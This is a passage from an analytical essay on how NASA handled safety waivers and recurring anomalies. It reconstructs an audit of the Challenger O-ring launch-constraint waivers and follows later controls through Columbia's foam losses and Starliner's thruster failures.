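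Boisjoly had a concrete reason to object. In his account of the teleconference, published by the Online Ethics Center in *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Thiokol's general manager, Jerry Mason, said during a private break that they had to make "a management decision". Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only the four senior executives voted. If managers and engineers had still shared a standard that night, Mason would not have needed to ask Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer.

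The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader version of this criticism, arguing that a cultural explanation can leave out the exercise of power. Vaughan does discuss power, but she locates much of it far from the launch decision, in White House and congressional budget decisions and in companies' influence on how engineers are trained. She describes the teleconference as heated but ultimately cooperative, because everyone conformed to the culture of production.

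One engineer's interview could support either view. He told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure". Vaughan treats this as an example of engineers accepting hierarchy. He was also describing his lack of power to stop the launch, and managers would not have had to overrule him if he had already learned to defer.

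The criticism is more persuasive for the night of 27 January than for the six waivers. The Rogers Commission described no meeting before those earlier flights at which executives reversed an engineering recommendation not to launch, as they did that night. Unequal power may still have discouraged people like Ebeling from making such a recommendation, but without one Mulloy had nothing to override.

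McDonald's part in the events supports more than one explanation. He represented Thiokol at Kennedy during the teleconference. According to the Online Ethics Center, he discovered at the launch that Stanley Reinartz had not passed the engineers' concerns to other NASA officials, and he told the Commission that the teleconference had taken place. That is evidence of failed communication, or of something worse. But McDonald had also signed the December letter asking Marshall to close the O-ring problems, and so had recently helped treat the damage as routine. It is easier to understand how the same man did both on Vaughan's account than on one that divides the participants into honest engineers and reckless managers.

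### When a change of standard is justified

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, give a simpler account of why limits loosen. Repeated success and gradual acclimatization make decision-makers more confident that the next attempt will succeed. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly differ, also keep adjusting the system as they learn from experience. This fine-tuning, as Starbuck and Milliken call it, lowers the probability of success and continues until something fails seriously.

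This account does not assume that engineers and managers thought alike, so it fits the conflicts of 1985 more easily than Vaughan's does. But it explains less about why a particular argument for flying seemed convincing, which her study of the reviews covers in detail.

A run of successes can even hide a rising risk. Suppose the risk of losing a flight starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point with each launch, because every safe return encourages managers to accept a little more risk. The chance that the first ten flights all succeed is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.90, or about 57 percent, so managers would more likely than not see ten successes in a row while the risk grew tenfold.

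NASA could not have kept its standards fixed, because nobody could predict everything about an experimental vehicle. Vaughan found a document from the Johnson Space Center's safety division, written before the first launch, that explained how engineers should decide whether the risks left after every precaution were acceptable. The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in assessments of parts throughout the Shuttle, so its use on the booster charts was not a sign of recklessness, though it did not make the reasoning on those charts sound.

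Vaughan regards the gradual acceptance of anomalies as part of all change, and she extends the idea to failing relationships and shifts in political ideology. Calling a new standard "normalization of deviance" therefore does not show by itself that the standard is wrong. Whether the change is justified depends on the evidence for it. A sound change rests on new knowledge of how the part works under the conditions in which it will be used. It also sets a limit in advance, and a result beyond that limit reopens the decision.

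By this test, some of the changes to the O-ring limits were reasonable. Hot-gas tests showed that a more deeply eroded ring could still seal, and this evidence did not depend on another flight surviving. The 200 psi leak check was a reasonable response to the failure on 51-B until nozzle joints that had passed it came back with blow-by. Mulloy's constraint also began as a proper response to a result beyond the predicted limit.

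Managers' decision to accept the damage from 61-A in October 1985 fails the test. The erosion of its nozzle ring exceeded the projected maximum, and they had no new evidence that a ring could safely erode more than they had predicted. Their only precedent was the failed ring on 51-B.

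## What an audit of exceptions would have reported

Marshall's managers compared the O-ring damage from each flight with earlier damage, but nobody seems to have compared the waivers with one another. In an audit of exceptions, the auditor compares waivers by listing every decision to proceed without meeting a requirement, checking what happened afterwards and testing whether the reasons still hold.

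This audit is a reconstruction based on documents and testimony that the Rogers Commission published after the accident. NASA's staff could have carried out its tests at the time.

### Listing the exceptions

At the Rogers Commission's last hearing, in May 1986, Sally Ride asked Lawrence Wear how many launch constraints he had been waiving from flight to flight. Wear had not looked it up. She then asked only about 61-C, the last mission before the disaster, and he still could not say. "I hope the answer is one," Ride told him, because a higher number would mean there were waivers the Commission did not know about.

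Under further questioning, Wear agreed that there were very few. He thought most of them concerned the joints, and he remembered one other, for a bonding fault in a nozzle. He could speak only for the motor, because he did not see the waivers for other parts of the Shuttle.

Marshall's record-keeping made Ride's question hard to answer. The Problem Assessment System had a file for each problem, where staff noted the flights for which they had lifted the constraint. To count the waivers for a single flight, someone would apparently have had to look through every file.

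The Commission's staff found the O-ring file through a monthly problem report that Thiokol wrote. An investigator learned of the report during an interview at the company, and one entry in it gave a Marshall record number. Marshall then searched its records and produced the file, which the Commission later reproduced on three pages. By then the public hearings were over. An auditor in 1985 could have found the file the same way.

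An audit would have done better to start from the list of open problems with critical hardware than from the waivers, because staff can set a requirement aside without calling it a waiver. Under Marshall's letter of September 1980, each open problem was a launch constraint by default. The list would have led the audit to the field joint's file, where staff wrote in March 1984 that erosion was "not a constraint". The register has nine rows, including the standing waiver of 1983 and Challenger's last flight, for which nobody recorded a waiver.

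| No. | Exception | Reason given | Expiry | Seal damage or heat found afterwards (depths in inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing waiver for the field joint, March 1983 | One seal was enough, and the second would usually work | None | Field joints on six flights before 51-L |
| 2 | Field-joint erosion exempted from the constraint rule, March 1984 | Predicted erosion was below the depth at which a ring had sealed | None | Field joints on five flights before 51-L |
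| 3 | Constraint waived for 51-F, July 1985 | 100 psi leak check, erosion test and erosion model | Launch | Heat on a nozzle ring |
| 4 | Constraint waived for 51-I, August 1985 | No nozzle O-ring damage reported from 51-F | Launch | Nozzle ring eroded 0.064 |
| 5 | Constraint waived for 51-J, October 1985 | Erosion on 51-I "within experience base" | Launch | None |
| 6 | Constraint waived for 61-A, October 1985 | O-ring performance on 51-J "nominal" | Launch | Nozzle ring eroded 0.075, gas past two field-joint rings |
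| 7 | Constraint waived for 61-B, November 1985 | Erosion on 61-A "within previously accepted experience" | Launch | Both nozzle rings eroded, gas past one |
| 8 | Constraint waived for 61-C, January 1986 | O-ring performance on 61-B "within experience base" | Launch | One nozzle ring eroded 0.011, gas past the other, field-joint ring eroded 0.004 |
| 9 | No waiver recorded for 51-L, January 1986 | Problem marked closed | None | Field joint failed |

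The Commission's Appendix H lists what reviewers heard about the previous flight as the reasons for each waiver after 51-F. Mulloy testified that he decided whether to waive the constraint by comparing the previous flight's damage with earlier damage.

### Checking the list against the inspections

An auditor could have checked whether the tracking files were complete by comparing them with the inspections of recovered boosters. By January 1986, 14 flights had returned with eroded, sooted or heated O-rings. According to a Marshall chronology revised after the accident, the damage from two of them, STS-2 and 61-C, was never reported to the tracking system.

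The STS-2 omission mattered more because that flight's 0.053 inches of erosion was the deepest found in a field joint on any recovered booster, and Mulloy's safety margin depended on that figure. Anyone who looked for the worst case in the tracking files would have missed it.

The unreported field-joint erosion on 61-C was only 0.004 inches deep. Randy Kehrli, a Commission investigator, wondered whether it had no tracking number because staff had already marked the O-ring problem as closed. Wear did not know why it had none, and Mulloy guessed that Thiokol had not yet written up the damage when the accident happened. An auditor on 27 January, 15 days after 61-C's launch, could hardly have called the missing number a violation, but could have pointed out that the files for both joints were now marked closed.

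The Commission blamed gaps in the system partly on the practice of tracking only damage outside earlier experience. That practice cannot explain the gap for STS-2, because nobody had seen O-ring erosion in flight before that mission.

### Grouping the exceptions by cause

Marshall kept one file for the field joint and another for the nozzle joint. Kehrli believed there was also a third, for a ground firing in May 1985 that eroded a nozzle ring. Filing by location could make related problems look separate, since both joints had putty and the same kind of seal, and Mulloy agreed that the main cause of erosion was gas coming through holes in the putty.

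Marshall's staff applied the launch constraint only to the nozzle joint's file, not the field joint's. On 23 January 1986 they closed both files with the same text, which began by noting erosion in both joints. The nozzle joint had the more dependable backup, which was a reason to treat the two separately. But if the same reasons were enough to close both files, staff should have counted a failure in one joint as evidence about the other.

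Grouping the exceptions by cause also extends the pattern back to 41-C in April 1984, the first launch after Marshall exempted field-joint erosion from the constraint rule. From 41-C through 61-C, the Shuttle flew 14 times with hot gas reaching the seals as a known, unresolved problem, and 11 of those flights returned with damaged or heated O-rings in at least one joint. The six formal waivers cover less than half of the 14 launches.

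### Testing authority, reasons and expiry

Someone had written by hand on the last page of the constraint file that the project manager could lift the constraint, and Mulloy confirmed that he had this authority. But the initials beside the entries belonged to Wear or to Jim Thomas, an engineer in Wear's office (not the Kennedy official of the same name). An auditor would have asked whether Mulloy had delegated the decision to them.

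Mulloy said the initials meant the readiness review had dealt with the problem. Marshall's quality staff also checked that reviewers had discussed it. Neither check required anyone outside the booster project to agree that the reason for flying was sound. Wear said he had never refused to waive a constraint, and if he had, the question would have gone to Mulloy's own board.

The auditor could have cited STS-9, in 1983, as an example of a waiver with a sound reason. The previous mission had returned with severe erosion of a nozzle, a different problem from the O-rings. Some people thought STS-9 could fly with the nozzles it had, but Mulloy disagreed. Crews rolled the Shuttle back from the pad and replaced the rear segment of a booster, which delayed the launch by about two months. The waiver for STS-9 was then based on a known cause and on evidence that the new nozzle did not have the same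 fault.

The entry for 51-F, in the passage that Kehrli and Mulloy read out at the hearing, wrongly cited a leak check at 100 psi. Crews had checked that flight's nozzle joints at 200 psi. Mulloy's project believed that putty had hidden the bad ring on 51-B during a check at the lower pressure.

The 100 psi figure may have been a clerical error. The entry may instead have described a separate argument about the backup, since it records that the check confirmed the seating of the secondary ring. Either way, the entry left out the one measure meant to stop the failure from recurring, and an auditor could have found that omission without knowing anything about O-ring physics.

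The best feature of the six waivers was that each expired at launch, but the project could renew them any number of times and did not tie them to a repair. Thiokol hoped to test a fix in a ground firing planned for January 1986. Mulloy could have made that date a deadline, after which further waivers would need approval from someone more senior.

### Testing closure and upward reporting

On 24 December 1985, Wear wrote to Joseph Kilminster at Thiokol about the motor's open problems. He counted 20, said only one had been closed in the past six months, and called the closure record "very poor". His subtotals, 11 problems opened in the past six months and 13 older ones, add up to 24, not 20. Whichever of the three numbers was wrong, the list had grown by at least six problems in those six months.

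Wear told the Commission that he wanted Thiokol to solve the problems faster, but a contractor can also improve its closure record by closing problems it has not solved. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring files on 10 December, before Wear wrote his letter, so the letter did not prompt that request, but it shows that the pressure continued. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, said staff interviews had established that Thomas told Thiokol to close every issue more than six months old. Thomas was therefore pressing for closures while his office was initialing waivers for one of the same problems.

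Marshall had opened the constraint file on 10 July, exactly five months before Thiokol asked to close it, so it did not meet the six-month standard. Thiokol also asked to close the field joint's file, which was nearly 22 months old. Brian Russell of Thiokol remembered the problem as one that had been open for six months or more, which was true of O-ring erosion in general but not of the constraint file.

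The stated grounds for closure were also inadequate. The entry of 23 January cited a Thiokol report of 30 August on improving the seals. The report was a plan for future work rather than a verified correction, and Thiokol acknowledged in its cover letter that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time.

Mulloy and Wear also gave different accounts of who could remove the problem from the tracking system. Mulloy said that closing the problem required Wear's agreement and that the file was still open without it. Wear said he had no power to remove the problem, because people well above him had set up the system.

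Mulloy and Wear blamed the mistaken closure for the missing waiver on 51-L, saying it was why the quality representative gave no warning about the problem before the readiness reviews. The dates do not quite fit this explanation, because the final closure entry is dated 23 January, after both the meeting of Marshall's booster board for 51-L (3 January) and the Level I review (15 January). Before those reviews, the file showed only that Marshall had received Thiokol's closure request on 18 December. If Mulloy and Wear were right about why there was no warning, staff had stopped raising the problem once Thiokol asked to close it, before anyone at the project had agreed.

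Thiokol's engineers defended the request as a way to reduce paperwork. Roger Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling said the company's task force and the readiness reviews already covered the problem, so tracking it a third time wasted effort. Commission member Joseph Sutter asked why they had not left such a critical item on every list to "have everybody get bugged by it". The tracking system's role strengthened his point. The quality representative's warnings came from that system, so taking the problem off its list could also keep it out of the readiness reviews.

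Upward reporting is simpler to check. Marshall was required to tell Level II about the constraint and did not. When Ride asked Mulloy whether he had ever mentioned at the higher reviews that he had waived a constraint on the nozzle joint, he said no.

An auditor who compared the review charts with the files would also have found that, shortly before Marshall opened the constraint file, Level I was told the 51-B problem was closed. At least once before, Level I had been told too soon that a matter was settled. According to Appendix H, on 17 March 1983 Mulloy listed the field joint's change of criticality as not an open item, 11 days before Headquarters approved the waiver that the change required.

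### Reports at three dates

The evidence changed between the second waived launch and the eve of Challenger's last flight. The table counts heat on an O-ring as damage.

| Finding | 30 September 1985 | 31 December 1985 | 27 January 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches under a waiver of the constraint | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Waived flights with nozzle O-ring damage | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Damaged flights among those with nozzle joints checked at 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
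| Launches under the 1983 standing waiver | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Constraint reported to Level II | No | No | No |
| State of the constraint file | Open | Open, with a closure request | Marked closed without project approval |

On 30 September, an auditor would have had only two waived launches to examine. One had returned with a heated ring and the other with erosion of 0.064 inches, but no gas had passed the primary ring on either flight. The best evidence against the waivers was the blow-by on 51-G, which flew in June before the constraint existed. An auditor could have reported that the remedy was in doubt, that Level II did not know about the constraint, and that the field joint had no constraint. The Level I review for 51-J had already taken place on 26 September, so a third waiver was imminent.

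By 31 December the case was much stronger. The erosion on 61-A was deeper than the maximum projected for that ring, and on 61-B gas had passed a primary nozzle ring despite the 200 psi check. Thiokol's closure request had been in the file for 13 days without a written answer. Wear later said his answer was no, but he never sent one. The auditor could have reported that Marshall had waived the constraint for five launches and was now being asked to remove it before the repair.

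This was also the most useful of the three dates, because the booster board for 51-L met three days later. A warning to that board and to Level II that the file was still open would have reached managers during the readiness reviews.

The most important finding on 27 January would have been that nobody had recorded a waiver for the flight on the pad, although the constraint was still in force according to both Mulloy and Wear. An auditor would have needed no engineering judgment to see this. The last entry in the file declared the problem closed, but its status was still marked "open", and Wear's name was printed under "approval" without his initials. An auditor would have had to read the file within four days of the closure entry to find this in time. The table's figures for that date assume that inspectors had already reported the damage to 61-C's nozzle joints, which is possible but uncertain.

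### What a check of signatures would have passed

A compliance audit tests whether people followed the required procedure, so an auditor might well have passed all six waivers. Mulloy had the authority to grant them, his staff had initialed the entries, and the readiness reviews had covered the joint in some form. The auditor would have reported the failure to notify Level II and the missing waiver for 51-L, but could have described both as paperwork errors.

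An auditor who checked each claim that damage was within experience against earlier measurements would also have found most of them accurate. The 0.064 inches lost on 51-I was slightly less than the 0.068 inches lost on 51-D, so the claim about 51-I was true even without counting the failure on 51-B. Only the claim about 61-A depended on counting that failure.

An audit could instead compare what each reason for a waiver predicted with what the next inspection found. The blow-by on 51-G had already weakened the case for the 200 psi check, and 61-B weakened it further. The comparison with past experience made no prediction that an inspection could contradict.

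An audit of this kind needs someone who knows the difference between erosion and blow-by and is free to disagree with the project's engineers. People can also dispute its findings. Mulloy could reasonably have replied that gas passing a ring briefly before it sealed was different from the complete failure on 51-B. The auditor would have answered that the written reason did not make this distinction, so the project had to revise it before using it again.

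### What the register would have missed

The constraint applied to a nozzle joint, but the failure of a field joint destroyed Challenger. An auditor who looked only at the six waivers would have written a critical report on the wrong joint. Ride asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint too. He said he had not really thought about it, then suggested that erosion of a secondary ring had seemed new and more serious than earlier damage.

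Even the scope of the constraint was unclear. Mulloy first told Keel that it related to the primary O-ring in the field joint, then agreed that the failure that prompted it had happened in the nozzle joint. One Marshall document applied it to every O-ring anomaly. An auditor would have had to get a written answer on which parts the constraint covered.

By then, there was evidence that the field joint was the greater danger. In late August 1985, Thiokol sent NASA a document with 43 possible designs for field joints and 20 for nozzle joints. In a passage the Commission quoted, the company wrote that the field joint "poses the greatest potential risk" because its secondary seal might lose contact with the metal. An auditor who followed the repair work as well as the waivers could have reported by 30 September that Thiokol was most worried about a joint that had no launch constraint.

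The effect of temperature would have been harder to find. The constraint did not mention temperature, and the first five waived flights all had joint temperatures between 75 and 81°F. The sixth, 61-C, had a joint temperature of 58°F, but its worst nozzle erosion was 0.011 inches, compared with 0.075 inches on 61-A at 75°F. An auditor looking for a temperature effect in the register alone might have concluded that cold was harmless.

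Mulloy had reasoned similarly. When David Acheson, another member of the Commission, asked why no one had ever considered cold a possible constraint, Mulloy replied that the erosion on the coldest earlier flight had been no worse than erosion seen at 80 degrees. A briefing that Thiokol gave Marshall on 10 September 1985 covered erosion and how well the secondary ring sprang back, but did not mention temperature.

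The missing evidence was in Russell's letter to Thomas of 9 August, which gave the results of the cold tests. If an auditor had asked the people who initialed each waiver what they had learned about the seals since the last one, the letter should have come up. The auditor would then have reported that nobody had considered this new information, without forecasting what would happen at 31°F.

### Whether a report would have changed the launch

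Anyone reconstructing this audit now knows which of NASA's many problems to look at, but an auditor in 1985 would have seen 20 open problems on the motor alone, and other projects kept their own lists. Using a rule that does not mention O-rings can reduce the effect of hindsight. For example, the auditor could have flagged any critical problem for which a project was about to waive the same constraint a third time after the damage had recurred. Under that rule, the auditor would have flagged the nozzle joint before 51-J, in late September or early October 1985, but not the STS-9 nozzle, because Mulloy had replaced the hardware.

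Ride's question matters because nobody knows how many other problems the same rule would have flagged. If Wear was right that the motor had very few waived constraints, the O-rings would have stood out in an audit of his project, but if the rest of the Shuttle had dozens, they might have been one entry on another long list in an audit of the whole program.

It is also unclear what the file looked like before the accident. The Commission examined a printout dated 26 February 1986. Allan McDonald of Thiokol said he had seen many such reports and did not recall seeing the constraint on them, but Kehrli pointed out that the entries dated from July 1985. Thiokol's copies may have lacked the flag, so an auditor would have needed Marshall's own file.

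The effect of a report would have depended heavily on who received it. Marshall's quality organization was part of James Kingsbury's directorate, and according to Russell, Kingsbury wanted old problems closed. Headquarters already knew a great deal about the damage. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* lists a memorandum to Level I from Irving Davids, a Headquarters official who visited Marshall because of the damage on 51-B. Headquarters had let the flights continue anyway, so another account of the erosion might have achieved little, but the number of waivers and the existence of the constraint would have been new to Headquarters.

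Level II would have learned the most from the audit, since Arnold Aldrich was responsible for the whole program and did not know about the constraint. The Air Force, which flew a similar joint on the Titan, might also have read it. General Donald Kutyna, a Commission member who had been in charge of the Titans until 1984, said that neither he nor the program office had heard of a large O-ring problem. Wear replied that his project had spent a day describing the joint to a group mainly from the Aerospace Corporation, which advised the Air Force. He said the project had asked for comparable data but he never received a response.

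Acheson raised the most serious objection to the idea that better records would have saved Challenger. He suggested to Mulloy that it made no difference whether the problem was formally closed, because the 200 psi leak check would have allowed the flight to go ahead anyway. Mulloy agreed. He had already told William Rogers that he would have responded to Thiokol's warning the same way if nobody had made the mistaken entry.

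If Mulloy alone had made the decision, Acheson was almost certainly right, and a correct file would have contained a seventh waiver. His argument would be weaker if an audit had brought in Level II, because someone who had not approved the earlier waivers would have had to accept the reasons. Even so, the project would normally have recorded that waiver at its readiness reviews in early January, weeks before anyone knew how cold the launch would be. Unless it set a minimum temperature, the waiver would still have been valid on the morning of 28 January.

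## Whether NASA's later controls on waivers held

After the accident, NASA cancelled every Shuttle waiver, including the standing one for the field joint. The Shuttle flew again in September 1988 with a redesigned booster joint. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (1989), which Congress had created to oversee NASA's safety work, reported that the agency granted new waivers only after careful analysis.

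The cancellation required NASA to reconsider every old exception, but only once. The Rogers Commission had also asked for changes meant to last. It told NASA to review its critical items, have the National Research Council audit that review, and set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency.

### Reviewing the critical items again

In March 1986 Shuttle managers ordered a new analysis of every critical part. The project office and its main contractor reviewed each part, and a contractor that had not worked on the part reviewed it in parallel. Martin Marietta, for example, checked Thiokol's motor. Level I had to approve every waiver again, and projects had to redesign any part that failed the review.

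The review nearly doubled the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items, from 2,369 before the accident to an estimated 4,686, according to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). Much of the increase came from new counting rules, under which analysts listed each component separately, even identical ones. The count for the main engine's turbomachinery alone rose from 8 to 67. By November 1987 the program's control board had approved 2,148 items.

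The Council worried that managers would give all these items equal attention, and it wanted NASA to rank them by probability as well as consequence. Before Challenger's last flight, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred on the Orbiter in flight without causing the worst-case disaster that analysts had assumed. NASA asked each project for its 20 greatest risks, but the ranking was to be done alongside preparations for the next flight and might not affect them.

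### One-sided reasons for keeping a part

The Council's main complaint about waivers concerned the rationale for retention, which the engineers responsible for the design usually wrote. The Council found that some of these documents listed the evidence in favor of a part but left out the evidence against it.

Its example was the December 1982 rationale for the booster joint. The rationale cited successful tests of 1,076 Titan joints but left out a burst test failure and the O-ring erosion on the Titan and the second Shuttle flight. Nobody updated it to include the later damage. It also did not mention temperature, which implied that temperature was not a problem.

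The Council also found no objective criteria for granting a waiver. In the meetings it audited, a waiver seemed to pass if nobody assigned further work, although NASA said the minutes recorded formal approvals. One review had 25 to 35 people in the room, and the Council thought groups that large could weaken each person's sense of responsibility.

NASA's new instructions required projects to resubmit a waiver when a change to the part, its tests or the crew's procedures affected the rationale. But some of the staff the Council interviewed were unsure or unaware of this requirement, and many regarded updates as routine bookkeeping. The Council recommended an independent evaluation of each rationale. It also wanted launch officials to justify in writing how they had dealt with every anomaly from earlier flights. That requirement would have addressed repeated damage directly, because new damage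 would have required a new decision even if nobody had changed the hardware.

### Waivers of launch criteria

NASA was waiving an average of two launch commit criteria per launch. Officials told the Council that this was a tiny share of about 2,000 criteria, that engineers usually knew of extra margin beyond the written limit, and that no such waiver had ever caused a problem on a mission. The Council nevertheless wrote that the practice "institutionalizes" waivers, and recommended that nobody have the power to waive most of the criteria.

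NASA chose a different control, which required a formal reassessment of the criterion after each waiver. This was well suited to recurring waivers because NASA would have to defend or change a limit that managers kept setting aside. However, the reassessment could also make the exception permanent by loosening the limit to match past practice.

### The new safety office

In July 1986 NASA created a Headquarters safety office whose head reported to the administrator. Its staff gained authority to sign off on design reviews, test results and launch approval. The Advisory Panel expected these signatures to help ensure that "every waiver gets the proper attention", but it had already seen project directors propose cuts to safety work.

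The office never had the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. The General Accounting Office had criticized this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it.

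After several close calls, NASA set up a team in 1999 to review the program. The team found deficiencies in the system for tracking waivers and found that the program was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 another group proposed giving an independent safety organization one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations.

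### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

Foam insulation covered the Shuttle's external tank, and pieces of it broke off during ascent. NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank's critical zone from shedding debris, and they required the Orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds.

On its first flight, in 1981, Columbia suffered so much debris damage that workers replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear Columbia for launch if they had known about the debris in advance. During the Challenger investigation, Arnold Aldrich cited the program's response to foam damage as an example of good risk management.

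NASA normally recorded serious foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. A designated organization had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. This rule resembled the one for a launch constraint, and managers' ways of satisfying it became weaker over time. Several of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a foam wedge over a fitting that joined the tank to the Orbiter.

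| Flight | Foam loss or damage | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Divots in the foam, one reaching into the ramp | Closed the anomaly after engineers made vent holes for trapped gas |
| STS-42, January 1992 | Two divots 8 to 12 inches across | Launched the next flight with the anomaly open |
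| STS-50, June 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece from the ramp area | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another not a safety issue |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam lost near the ramp and elsewhere | Closed the anomalies as "in-family", or within experience |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits on the Orbiter, 109 larger than an inch | Tried a fix that failed, then accepted the risk |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Declared no anomaly and launched twice more before the analysis was due |

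After STS-7, managers repaired the damage without correcting its cause. Later they stopped treating foam as a safety problem and regarded it mainly as a "turnaround" matter, meaning repair work between flights.

NASA's definitions did not support this change. The agency defined an accepted risk as one that engineers understood and whose circumstances they considered unlikely to recur. But foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images, and engineers were still studying why it happened. Mulloy had disregarded a similar condition when he waived the launch constraint.

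STS-27R, one of the first missions after Challenger, had provided a clear warning. In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off the Orbiter. Its commander, Robert Gibson, later said that hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminum plate had not been underneath. In its report three months later, the Advisory Panel called the mission a success and recommended better insulation wherever loose pieces could hit the Orbiter.

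### The decision after STS-112

NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the foam loss on STS-112 as an In-Flight Anomaly. The program's control board instead asked the tank project to find the cause and propose a correction. The deadline was 5 December 2002, after the planned launch of STS-113, and the board later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, STS-107.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued that foam loss had never caused "Safety of Flight" damage. His slides also stated that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong, and that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. The latter claim was no reason to fly, because it meant the known problem was as likely as ever to recur.

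The Headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam. It counted only the 61 flights since the last loss that it knew of, and it treated the left and right ramps alike, although no one had ever seen the right one fail. With two ramps per flight, one loss in 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which may explain the 99 percent estimate. The Columbia Board later found left-ramp losses on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. Without Columbia's last flight, the rate was six in 71, which gives about a 16 percent chance of at least one loss in the next two launches.

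NASA's head of safety questioned the tank project's reasoning at the review. The participants then agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight" issue, and STS-113 flew with no change to the tank. The safety office had taken part in the decision, as the Rogers Commission had wanted, but the office's own calculation had made the risk look smaller.

The readiness documents for STS-107 did not mention the foam loss on STS-112, because program rules required a discussion of anomalies but not of assigned actions. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp broke off and struck Columbia's wing. As with the O-rings in January 1986, nothing on the official list prompted reviewers to discuss the problem, this time because managers had never declared the STS-112 foam loss an anomaly.

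The Board also found that NASA had no process for updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly. Engineers had to revisit the analysis when they changed a design or replaced a component, but not when an unchanged part failed again. The National Research Council had identified much the same gap 15 years earlier.

### The comparison with Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called Diane Vaughan as a witness on how organizations handle risk. According to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), the Board studied the normalization of deviance in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents and paid attention to waivers of requirements. The Board concluded that inadequate concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety program and schedule pressure had all returned by the time of Columbia's last flight. It did not claim that NASA had managed the Shuttle just as it had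 before Challenger.

The foam decisions fit Vaughan's account well, because managers used each safe landing as a reason to accept the next foam loss. They fit the failed-communication explanation less well. Senior officials had not known about the launch constraint before Challenger, but the readiness review covered the foam loss on STS-112 and the reasons for flying, so better reporting alone would not have stopped those launches.

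NASA also had twice as many waivers for critical systems in 2003 as when Challenger flew, according to a count by the newspaper Florida Today cited in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a Space.com article. The article gives the number as 1,672 but doesn't make clear which year it refers to. The increase made a reviewer's job much harder, but it does not prove that the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous, because changes in the counting rules after 1986 could account for part of it.

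### An independent owner for requirements

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended taking waivers away from the Shuttle program and making an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board also wanted NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress.

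NASA also reduced the number of waivers. Wayne Hale, the program's deputy manager, said removing "clutter and out-of-date paperwork" would help managers focus on real problems. A shorter list makes repeated exceptions easier to find, but deleting an obsolete waiver does not make the vehicle safer.

Some members of the group that assessed NASA's return to flight wrote in comments published by SpaceRef that it may have been a mistake for NASA to accept all of the Board's return-to-flight recommendations before analyzing what they would involve. They wrote that NASA should first have compared the recommendations with the risks it was already tracking. This is a fair criticism of how NASA set its priorities, but it does not address Turcotte's point about who should approve exceptions.

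NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine, rather than a single authority for waivers. NASA adopted them in NPR 7120.5D, a set of program management rules since replaced, and presented them as its answer to the Board's recommendation.

Several of the rules would have applied to Mulloy's waivers:

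- An engineering authority who also has program responsibilities cannot decide alone to waive a requirement set at that level. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* requires the agreement of another authority without that dual role.
- The organizations that agreed to a requirement must agree to its waiver, unless they have formally delegated the decision. The next level of management must also hear of the request promptly, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*.
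- Under the more recent NPR 8715.3E, NASA makes its chief of safety and mission assurance the approving authority for exceptions to agency mission assurance requirements. The chief delegates most of these decisions to a safety authority assigned to the program or project, but keeps some, including those on orbital debris.
- For software, NASA often requires approval from two technical authorities in different organizations, and NASA tells projects to keep the reasons for exceptions in retrievable records.

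Under the first of these rules, someone outside the booster project would probably have had to agree to each O-ring waiver. The duty to inform the next level is a smaller improvement, because NASA already had such a rule for launch constraints in 1985 and Marshall did not follow it. None of these provisions takes earlier waivers into account, so a technical authority could approve a sixth waiver of the same requirement under the same procedure as the first.

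### Starliner and the unexplained anomaly

The findings of an independent investigation team, which NASA published on 19 February 2026, suggest that the agency continued to accept recurring faults after it introduced technical authorities. The team investigated the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carried two astronauts toward the International Space Station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost maneuverability. NASA later brought it back without its crew.

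Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of those flights had often stopped at the direct cause, applied a fix or accepted an "unexplained anomaly" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). He said they had sometimes got even the direct cause wrong. NASA had used the same category in 1992 for two gouges in the leading edge of a Shuttle's wing, which it recorded as unexplained but probably caused by orbital debris when it closed the anomaly.

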